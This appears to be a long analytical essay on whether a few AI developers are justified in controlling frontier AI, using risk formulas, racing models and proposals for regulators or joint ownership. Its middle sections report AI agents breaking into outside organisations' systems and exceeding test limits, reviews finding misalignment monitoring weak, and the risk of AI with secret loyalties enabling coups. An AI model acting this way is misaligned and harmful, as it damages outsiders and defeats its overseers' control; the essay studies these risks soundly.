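Controllers might also cause a catastrophe on purpose, for instance by using a powerful system to seize a government. A single controller would have no rival to expose or resist it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such abuse is 30% with one controller and 30%/*n* with *n* controllers, and that each controller still has a 5% chance of a mistaken release.

| Controllers | Mistaken release | Abuse of power | Sum |
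|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 15.0% | 24.8% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 7.5% | 26.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 3.0% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 1.5% | 65.7% |

Going from one controller to three adds about nine percentage points of risk from mistakes but removes twenty points of risk from abuse. After that, the added mistakes outweigh the reduction in abuse. (Adding the two risks counts the cases in which both happen twice. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 33.5% with one controller, 22.8% with three and 64.7% with twenty, so three is still the best number.)

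The percentages are invented, but the model shows that an argument for few controllers is not automatically an argument for one. Proving that twenty developers would be too many does not prove that one would be safer than three. The best number depends on the figures. If each controller had a 20% chance of a mistaken release, one controller would be best, with a sum of 50% compared with 51% for two. If that chance were 1%, the best number would be six. Anyone who argues for a single controller therefore needs evidence about abuse as well as mistakes.

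The model also assumes that developers judge independently, which could easily be false, since they hire from the same pool of people and use similar safety tests. If they all trusted the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, and in the extreme case the risk would stay at 5% however many developers there were. That would favour more controllers. The table also treats a lasting dictatorship and a disaster from which people can recover as equally bad. If the dictatorship is worse, that too would favour more controllers.

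Other changes favour fewer controllers. If controllers colluded instead of restraining one another, or if each could seize power alone, extra controllers would add to the risk of abuse. Extra developers might also push one another to hurry, which would raise *p*. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to tell whether the best number of controllers is higher or lower than the present one.

### How long a restriction lasts

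Controllers can keep a dangerous capability scarce only until someone else makes it freely available. The most likely way for this to happen is through the release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the model after release, and users can remove its safeguards.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka measured each lag by counting back to the day a closed model first reached the open model's score on an index of general ability. Earlier models had similar lags. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

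Other measurements give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. Mozilla favours open models, but the research group Epoch AI has also estimated an average gap of about four months. The gap is larger for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

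So a capability that appears in a closed model today will probably be available to anyone within three to seven months. The real delay could be longer, because these comparisons start from a closed model's public release and, as Raschka notes, companies may have had equally good private models for some time before that. A company that kept a system entirely to itself might gain even more time, especially if open-weight developers learn from the answers that public models give. But an open-weight model that is behind the frontier can still be dangerous if it is good enough for a particular attack.

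Bostrom considers secrecy a stopgap at best, but he thinks even a little time can be useful. How useful it is depends on what people do with it. A few months is enough for a software company to repair a known flaw, but not for a health ministry to prepare for a pathogen nobody has identified.

The short lag also limits what the catastrophe argument can justify. The argument may support withholding a particular capability until defenders are ready or an equivalent model is free to download, whichever comes first. Once people can download an equivalent, restriction no longer keeps the capability from anyone determined to have it. By then the controllers will have a newer system, which they may say is too dangerous to share. They may be right, but they need to make the case again for each system, and justifying a series of temporary restrictions does not justify permanent control.

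### Attackers and defenders

Epoch AI tested how much an attacker could do with a model that is already freely available. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the updates reach all users, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw while some users are still exposed to it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

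This was a controlled test, so it is weak evidence of how many criminals would do the same, or how many could have done it without AI. The risk that an open-weight model *adds* is the difference between what attackers can do with it and what they could do anyway. A skilled attacker could already study a published repair, but the model seems to add substantially to the risk because the work now costs about a thousand dollars and needs much less skill, and no company can cut the attacker off. However, restricting frontier models would not have stopped this attack, which used a model well behind the frontier. Firefox's developers could reduce the danger without controlling any AI model, by delivering their updates faster.

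Events in autumn 2026 have made some supporters of open models less confident. In October, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to call it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise. He also sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that "the system" is working, since more people and money are going into repairs. These interpretations could both be true, because the effect of finding more flaws depends on whether attackers or defenders reach them first.

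That is why restriction can backfire. Defenders who cannot use the closed models have no better tools than attackers who use open-weight ones. They would be safer if they had the stronger models for those three to seven months. If a company gives selected defenders early access, restriction does help defence more than attack, but the company then chooses whom to protect. It may include a large bank and leave out a small hospital that runs the same software, which leaves the hospital less safe and less well placed than the bank. A controller who relies on the catastrophe argument should be able to justify such a choice by where the danger is greatest, not by who its best customers are.

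The balance is probably different in biology. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish details that could help people build a weapon or a defence. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders must develop a treatment, test it and get it to millions of people. Restricting access does more good where defence is slower, so a company could have good reasons to restrict help with biology but poor reasons to restrict help with finding software flaws.

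### Whether the controllers are safe

If the controllers' own systems are likely to cause a disaster, keeping those systems in few hands offers limited protection. One danger is *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It thought it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. But if they did, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

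METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

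This scrutiny was limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, so their criticism is credible within those limits. It matters a good deal for the catastrophe argument, because a model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves, and the controllers are trying to improve it.

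In November METR examined a different danger, that AI systems might speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to manage the results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This may well be a sincere safety concern, but everyone else outside the company still has to rely on METR's word for the most important findings.

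Developers' own AI agents have harmed outsiders during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude had been led to believe that it was in a simulation, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four incidents, from January, which the company found only in August after gathering material to share with METR. A much larger search later found nothing else as serious.

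Government control does not remove the problem. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, but when it tested Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

In the Claude cases the testers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, so the cases don't represent how the models behave for customers. But they show that a system can hurt outsiders before anyone decides to release it. The formula's chance of a mistake should therefore include accidents in testing, and each extra developer that trains and tests such systems adds to that chance. In that respect the incidents support having fewer developers, but they also count against letting those few supervise themselves. Anthropic found the January incident while preparing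 to let outsiders look at its records, and might not have found it otherwise.

Outsiders can also scrutinize several developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that the participating companies use internally.

### Would careless developers be worse?

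A defender of the present controllers can accept these criticisms and reply that less careful developers would make a catastrophe more likely still. There is some evidence for this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, gave companies in summer 2025 for their preparations against existential threats. Anthropic received the best grade, a D, and two Chinese developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), scored zero. These grades suggest that some developers are more careful than others, but not that any is careful enough. They are also more than a year old and cover published plans and research as well as what companies do in practice.

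The formula shows how much a careless developer could matter. If three careful developers each have a 5% chance of a mistaken release, the chance of at least one is 14%. Adding a fourth developer with a 30% chance raises the total to 40%. Reducing the careful developers from three to one would then lower it only to 33.5%. Most of the benefit would come from stopping the careless one, which would return the total to 14%. Bostrom similarly says that caution by the first developer helps only if no "onrush of incautious actors" follows.

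The reply gives careful companies a strong reason not to hand their most dangerous systems to careless ones, but it does much less to justify their other powers. Anthropic can keep its own models closed, but that does not stop Z.ai from building GLM and publishing the weights. Only someone with authority over all the developers could prevent that, and a national government might not have enough authority. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, if everyone defers to national law, the same problem reappears between countries, because the country most optimistic about a technology is the most likely to allow it.

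The carelessness of others also does not excuse a careful company from supervision. An inspector who could examine Anthropic's systems and stop a dangerous test would not make any other developer more reckless. The company might object that inspections would slow it down and let a careless rival overtake it. But it would then be predicting who would gain power if it lost its lead, as well as arguing that few controllers are safer than many, and it would need separate evidence for that prediction.

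## Testing the claim that someone worse would hold the power

The worse-concentration argument depends on predictions about who would gain power and how they would use it. It has four premises:

1. If the present controllers gave up the power, a rival would get it.
2. The rival would use it worse.
3. The present controllers keep the rival from getting it by holding it themselves.
4. Their own power does not become the thing they feared.

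The argument fails if any of these is false. If Anthropic slowed down, its customers and engineers might go to several companies, none of which would dominate. A rival might be greedier or more secretive than the present controllers without being more dangerous. The controllers might build a system first and then have it stolen. In 2017, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk sent two OpenAI co-founders an article about China's plans for AI and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." And people who take power to prevent a dictatorship may then be able to impose one themselves.

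Defenders have good reason to say that the technology will not go away if one company gives it up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at every kind of intellectual work. People who dismissed concerns about safety ran several of these programmes. But with so many programmes, stopping one bad rival from getting the power does not stop the others.

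### OpenAI's founders on dictatorship

OpenAI began with a version of this argument. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where the right use was not obvious, five people would decide. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, and Musk agreed.

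In his first email, Altman gave no reason to think that Google would be worse. Musk gave one in February 2016, when he complained that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that no single company or person should control AI, and that this was why they had created OpenAI.

By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were planning a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to run it. He told them that he would "unequivocally have initial control", although he expected this to change quickly. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, emailed him under the subject "Honest Thoughts". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they told him it was a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They also told Sam Altman that they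 did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023.

OpenAI published these emails while defending itself against Musk in court, so it had a motive to choose the ones that made him look bad. "Honest Thoughts" is still good evidence, because it is nearly as awkward for Altman as for Musk. Its writers also admitted that the prospect of money two or three years later had kept them from pressing Musk about control.

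### Anthropic and the authoritarian rival

Amodei gives two reasons for building frontier AI, and only one of them is the worse-concentration argument.

Amodei hopes to improve the industry by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's founders expected to lower the total risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". They expected other companies to copy its safety techniques, compete with it for conscientious staff and learn from its published analyses of risk. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice.

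Amodei's other reason is about who would hold the power. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, argues that declining to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he said that one reason not to stop or pause was to keep such states from building it first. He still calls going as fast as possible reckless. He proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on a slower pace and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while the United States keeps its lead.

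This view is widespread. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. The view rests on the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a technological lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. If AGI gave China such an advantage, its government might entrench censorship and one-party rule everywhere, and nobody would be strong enough to undo it. Anyone who accepts that this could happen has a serious reason to prevent it.

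Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish a country's selfish reason to win the race to AGI from the claim that its victory would be much better for the world. Only the claim about the world could be an impersonal reason. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the rest. If it could not, the other countries would have time to catch up, and coming second would be much less frightening.

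### Swapping the names

Anyone can make the worse-concentration argument, which is that they should hold the power because otherwise someone worse would. Musk could say this about Hassabis, Altman about Musk, and a Chinese official about the United States. If the argument justified power for everyone who sincerely believed it, it would justify every competitor in the same race.

A role-reversal test separates better versions of this claim from worse ones. The speaker has to say what makes a holder of power worse without naming anyone, then apply that standard to himself as well as to his rival. "They don't share our values" fails because "our" means something different for each speaker. Sutskever and Brockman's standard, that nobody should be in a position to become a dictator merely by deciding to, passes because it applies to them as much as to Hassabis or Musk. They seem to have understood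 this, since they offered to give up personal control and make themselves "easily firable". But a firing can be hard to make last, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when it removed Sam Altman and he returned as chief executive within days.

The test requires a standard, which is then checked against the facts to see who meets it. Someone might object that this puts a tyrant, who wrongly says that his opponents would be worse, on the same level as them. But the test does not assume that all speakers are equally right.

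Some differences between possible holders of power remain even when the names are changed. One holder may answer to courts that can overrule it and to voters who can replace the officials supervising it, while another answers to a ruling party that nobody can remove. An American company does better by this standard than a Chinese one. A federal court sided with Anthropic against the Defense Department in August, whereas a Chinese developer in a dispute with the army could not count on a similar ruling. Two state attorneys general also changed how OpenAI makes safety decisions.

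This is a good impersonal reason, but it justifies less than the controllers need. It favours countries with independent courts and real elections, and all four American companies are in the same country. If Anthropic slowed down alone, the lead would probably go to OpenAI or Google. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A three-month delay by one of them would therefore leave another American company in front. The danger from China is a reason for the American companies not to slow down *together* by more than their joint lead, unless China slows down too, but it gives none of them a reason to stay ahead of the others.

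A defender who prefers one American company to another would need to point to differences in how they govern themselves, such as whether anyone can dismiss the chief executive or whether outsiders can see how the company tests its models. Musk would fare badly by this standard because he controls SpaceX's shareholder votes. But a controller who uses it commits himself to changing his own company if it falls short.

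Amodei has applied something like the standard to his own government. When a CBS interviewer asked in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He was unsure about "handing over" and preferred joint oversight, which he thought would take years to set up. Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted to build the technology, and that a democratic process would begin with that decision. He has a point, because if accountability to voters is what makes an American company better than a Chinese one, the company cannot wait until after the main decision to consult them.

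### How a race makes people careless

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* treats each developer's chance of a mistake as fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let that chance depend on the competition.

In their model, *n* teams try to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

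Consider the case in which no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

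*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

(If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions.) The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with the number of teams and with enmity.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

*s* = Δ/*e*

At that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to catch up. A close race therefore leaves the leader with almost no room for caution. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

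| Teams | *e* = 1, capabilities unknown | *e* = 1, capabilities public | *e* = 0.5, capabilities unknown | *e* = 0.5, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

Adding teams can make disaster less likely. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. With *μ* = 1, it rises from 56% to 72%.

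Enmity poses a problem for the worse-concentration argument, because claiming that a rival would be terrible means claiming that *e* is high. A leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4 if *e* is 0.5, but only 0.2 if *e* is 1. So the more firmly a company believes the argument, the more danger it will accept to win. Even a company that is right about its rival may make a disaster more likely. Brockman saw this problem in January 2018, when he wrote to Musk that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

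The model cannot show that a careful company should stay out of a race, because its teams all care equally about safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, offers numbers for the opposite case. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology quickly, and only a 60% chance when anyone else does, he thinks stopping alone is a bad bet. That calculation leaves out two things. Anthropic might not win even if it stays in, and staying in might make everyone less careful. Let *a* be its chance of winning, and *d* the number of percentage points by which its presence lowers the chance of a good outcome. The chance of a good outcome is then:

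- 60 without Anthropic, and
- 60 + 20*a* − *d* with it.

Staying in helps only if 20*a* is greater than *d*. In a race among four equal companies, *a* is a quarter, so the benefit is five points. That benefit disappears if Anthropic's presence makes the race five points more dangerous. In the table's first column, adding a third team raises the danger by 17 points. Those figures come from an extreme case, but they show that *d* could easily be as large as the benefit.

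Amodei accepts that *d* is not zero. He writes that being ahead lets Anthropic pull other companies up more forcefully, but "also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses these points to argue that the case for being first is weak if Anthropic's example makes rivals hurry as well as behave better, and if it could set much the same example from second place. To meet the comparative condition, Amodei would have to show that leading does enough additional good, compared with following closely, to outweigh the extra speed.

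### Would rivals race anyway?

Controllers often answer that they can't choose the speed. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers therefore asked the US government to support tools for slowing everyone down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing, although both would prefer that neither did. They object that this reasoning treats the other country's choice as fixed, when a country can influence it. If China races partly because the United States does, then "they would do it anyway" is partly false, and American racing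 helps create the rival it is meant to guard against.

Some evidence exists about how rivals respond, although none of it comes from real AI companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. He sets the risk at 75% for three racing laboratories, following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model then gives 53% for two and 81% for four or five. When one of the three cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

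In Gan's model, one company's restraint does some good, but much less than a common rule. The result is illustrative, and Gan notes that if the prize were smaller, rivals could respond to a little restraint by speeding up. The model also treats all laboratories as identical, so it leaves out any harm from a worse winner.

A lead can also make those who are trailing more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Executives and officials may behave differently from participants in an experiment. If they don't, a policy of keeping China well behind would make Chinese developers less careful, which is part of what the policy's supporters fear.

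### What a lead has paid for

Armstrong and colleagues' leader spends its whole lead on precautions. If real companies did that, a lead would be worth having for everyone's sake.

The clearest recent test came on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to align the model better and make its weights harder to steal. No incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

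The AI Futures Project was less impressed, and estimates in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Its forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect. They expect a larger effect from another Anthropic commitment, an experiment in which the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve AI capabilities. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

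Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead over China, but two to three days is less than 2%. The smaller figure measures the delay in dangerous capabilities, and by that measure Anthropic has given up very little. However, Anthropic said it wanted the time mainly for security and alignment, and six weeks of such work could be useful even if those capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing how the company used the time. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished training one set of models and moved on to refining them, as it would have done anyway. Nothing Anthropic has published settles this. RogerDearnaley pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which is harder to explain as routine.

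Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz says it sometimes has and sometimes hasn't. Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was very concerned about a commercial race to the bottom, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic went public twelve days before it announced the training delay.

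A company might not have enough time to make AI safe even if it used its entire lead for safety work. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. By his account, American companies are rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones, so their lead alone could not give them two years. He would make up some of the difference by restricting China's access to chips. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and would rather pause AI research soon and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If talks failed, he would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing. Even this critic thinks it matters who wins, but he would rely on a lead only if talks failed, whereas the companies' plan depends on one.

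### Becoming the thing feared

Sutskever and Brockman worried about what Musk might do once he had control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) raises the same worry about anyone who controls sufficiently advanced AI. Forethought, the research group that published the report, warns that an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy. It lists the people most likely to stage one as leaders of frontier AI projects, who themselves control the AI, heads of state and military officials.

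The argument of *AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to fight for them and civil servants have to carry out their orders, and either can refuse. AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking could remove that protection in three ways:

- An institution's leaders could replace its staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
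- Someone could give a system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, so that it serves him while appearing to serve its users.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems and use them to gain power over everyone else.

No one has carried out such a coup, and the report is about systems more capable than any that existed when it appeared. It analyzes how a coup could happen, so it cannot establish how likely one is. But people who argue from the danger of a Chinese AI dictatorship already accept that AI could make a dictatorship possible, so they can't consistently dismiss the same mechanism when the person in charge is American.

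The report also weakens the claim that courts and voters make a democratic country a safer holder of this power. A court's ruling constrains a president or an executive only if other people act on it. If AI systems loyal to one leader did most of the work of an army or a ministry, the ruling might change nothing. So a country with accountable institutions could lose them by winning the race, and a single national or allied project would face this danger too.

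A company with a two-year lead could be very careful about safety, but nobody would be able to resist it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a long lead allows the winner to be careful. Davidson and colleagues treat concentration between AI projects as a risk factor for a coup, because a project far ahead of the others has capabilities that nobody else can match.

Some of the remedies avoid this conflict. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, and audit their systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to supervise the projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Concentration within a company is a separate risk factor, and the company can reduce it without giving up any of its lead. For example, auditing Claude or Grok for secret loyalty to its maker's chief executive would not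 show Beijing how to build either model. The report also recommends sharing the strongest systems with several parties, which is harder to adopt because a rival could steal a system from anyone who has access to it.

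## Comparing arrangements that concentrate power less

Auditing a model for secret loyalties makes a coup less likely, but it leaves the company's leaders with their power over everyone else. Anyone defending that power also has to compare it with arrangements that would reduce it. Under Kolodny's comparative condition, the defense fails if a clearly less unequal arrangement would do at least as well.

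There are four main alternatives. Developers could release their models to everyone. Private companies could keep building them under a public regulator with a veto. Governments, or the companies jointly, could own them. Or everyone could stop building more powerful models, so that nobody would control them.

### The best case for each alternative

Wide release would mean publishing a model's weights, after which no company could decide who uses it. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk and argues that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access. If everyone had the same models, no president or chief executive could use a monopoly on them to take over a country, and a small hospital would have the same tools as a large bank. Even if wide release did only as well as concentrated control, the companies' justification would fail,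 because wide release removes most of the inequality.

Sam Altman makes a different case for broad access. In August he said he was worried that a few companies or people would end up controlling AI, and that this could happen if people were so nervous about the technology that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). In October he told Politico that the world should accept "bounded risks" in exchange for benefits, liberty and agency, but should refuse catastrophic ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). He understood why some people would want a single San Francisco laboratory to hold the technology and hand out its benefits, but he called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Slashdot, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He also thinks developers make AI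 safer by putting it into use, reporting what goes wrong and correcting it, according to the Chinese site Huxiu (2026, *Sam Altman最新访谈*).

This is a good argument about scams and most hacking, where people can recover from a mistake and learn from it. It doesn't extend to catastrophes, and Altman doesn't claim that it does. It also supports letting more people *use* AI, which is different from letting more people control it. OpenAI's strongest models are closed, and the only open-weight models Wheatley mentions are two that the company released last year. A customer with full access to ChatGPT still has no say in what OpenAI trains next or what risks it takes. So Altman's argument counts against a company that hoards its models, but it does not justify his own power over OpenAI's.

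A regulator with a veto would let companies keep building useful models while leaving the final decision on a release to someone who doesn't profit from it. The regulator could also stop the most careless developer, which no company can do to its rivals. In a September letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Amodei has proposed a regulator similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse a release.

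Altman accepts something similar for the most advanced models. In October he told OpenAI's staff that he favoured an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). Developers could continue their research but would have to accept inspections and safety limits once a model passed a set threshold. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* had taken his August interview to mean that governments should not regulate AI. In October he took a narrower position, opposing licences for models a generation or two behind the frontier, even if some harm followed, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026).

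Some people who want oversight doubt that a central regulator could keep up. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers update their models almost weekly. He would have the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers, and would regulate whole companies instead of single models. Companies that joined would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. But companies could decline to join, so the scheme would transfer much less power than a veto would.

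Joint ownership could end the race between developers, and with it the pressure to cut precautions. A public owner would have no investors to satisfy, and countries without a frontier company could have seats on its board. Speaking to his staff, Altman called a merger of the leading laboratories the "Demis plan", presumably after Demis Hassabis. A merged project would take power from the present controllers, but it would have no rivals, so its director might have more power than any of them has now. Joint ownership reduces the inequality only if many people can appoint the director, see what the project is doing and stop it.

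Altman's talk also covered a plan that would concentrate power further, in which one company gets so far ahead that it can stop everyone else. The headline of The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* describes this as a firm that "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips rivals need. Altman rejects this plan, but Kolodny's condition does not exclude it from the comparison, since an office must do at least as well as *any* alternative, including a more unequal one. Anyone who defends the plan would still have to count the danger of a dictatorship against it.

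The case for a moratorium is the simplest. If nobody builds a more powerful system, nobody can have power over others by controlling it, and researchers get more time to learn how to make such systems safe. The closest that controllers have come to proposing one is a limit on capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Development would continue below the limit. A true moratorium would also have to bind open-weight developers, who are only months behind, so somebody would need the power to inspect data centres around the world. That power would be narrower than the power to build the systems, but it would still need a justification.

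### A worked comparison

Suppose that preventing a catastrophe is the only consideration, and that three arrangements carry the yearly risks below. The figures are invented. The last column gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years if the yearly risk stays the same.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 5.0% | 40.1% |
| Three firms, no regulator | 2.0% | 18.3% |
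| The same firms with a regulator | 1.8% | 16.6% |

Control by the three firms is much safer than open release, so it would meet the comparative condition if these were the only two options. It fails the condition because adding a regulator would be safer still. A defense that compares the firms' control only with open release omits this third option.

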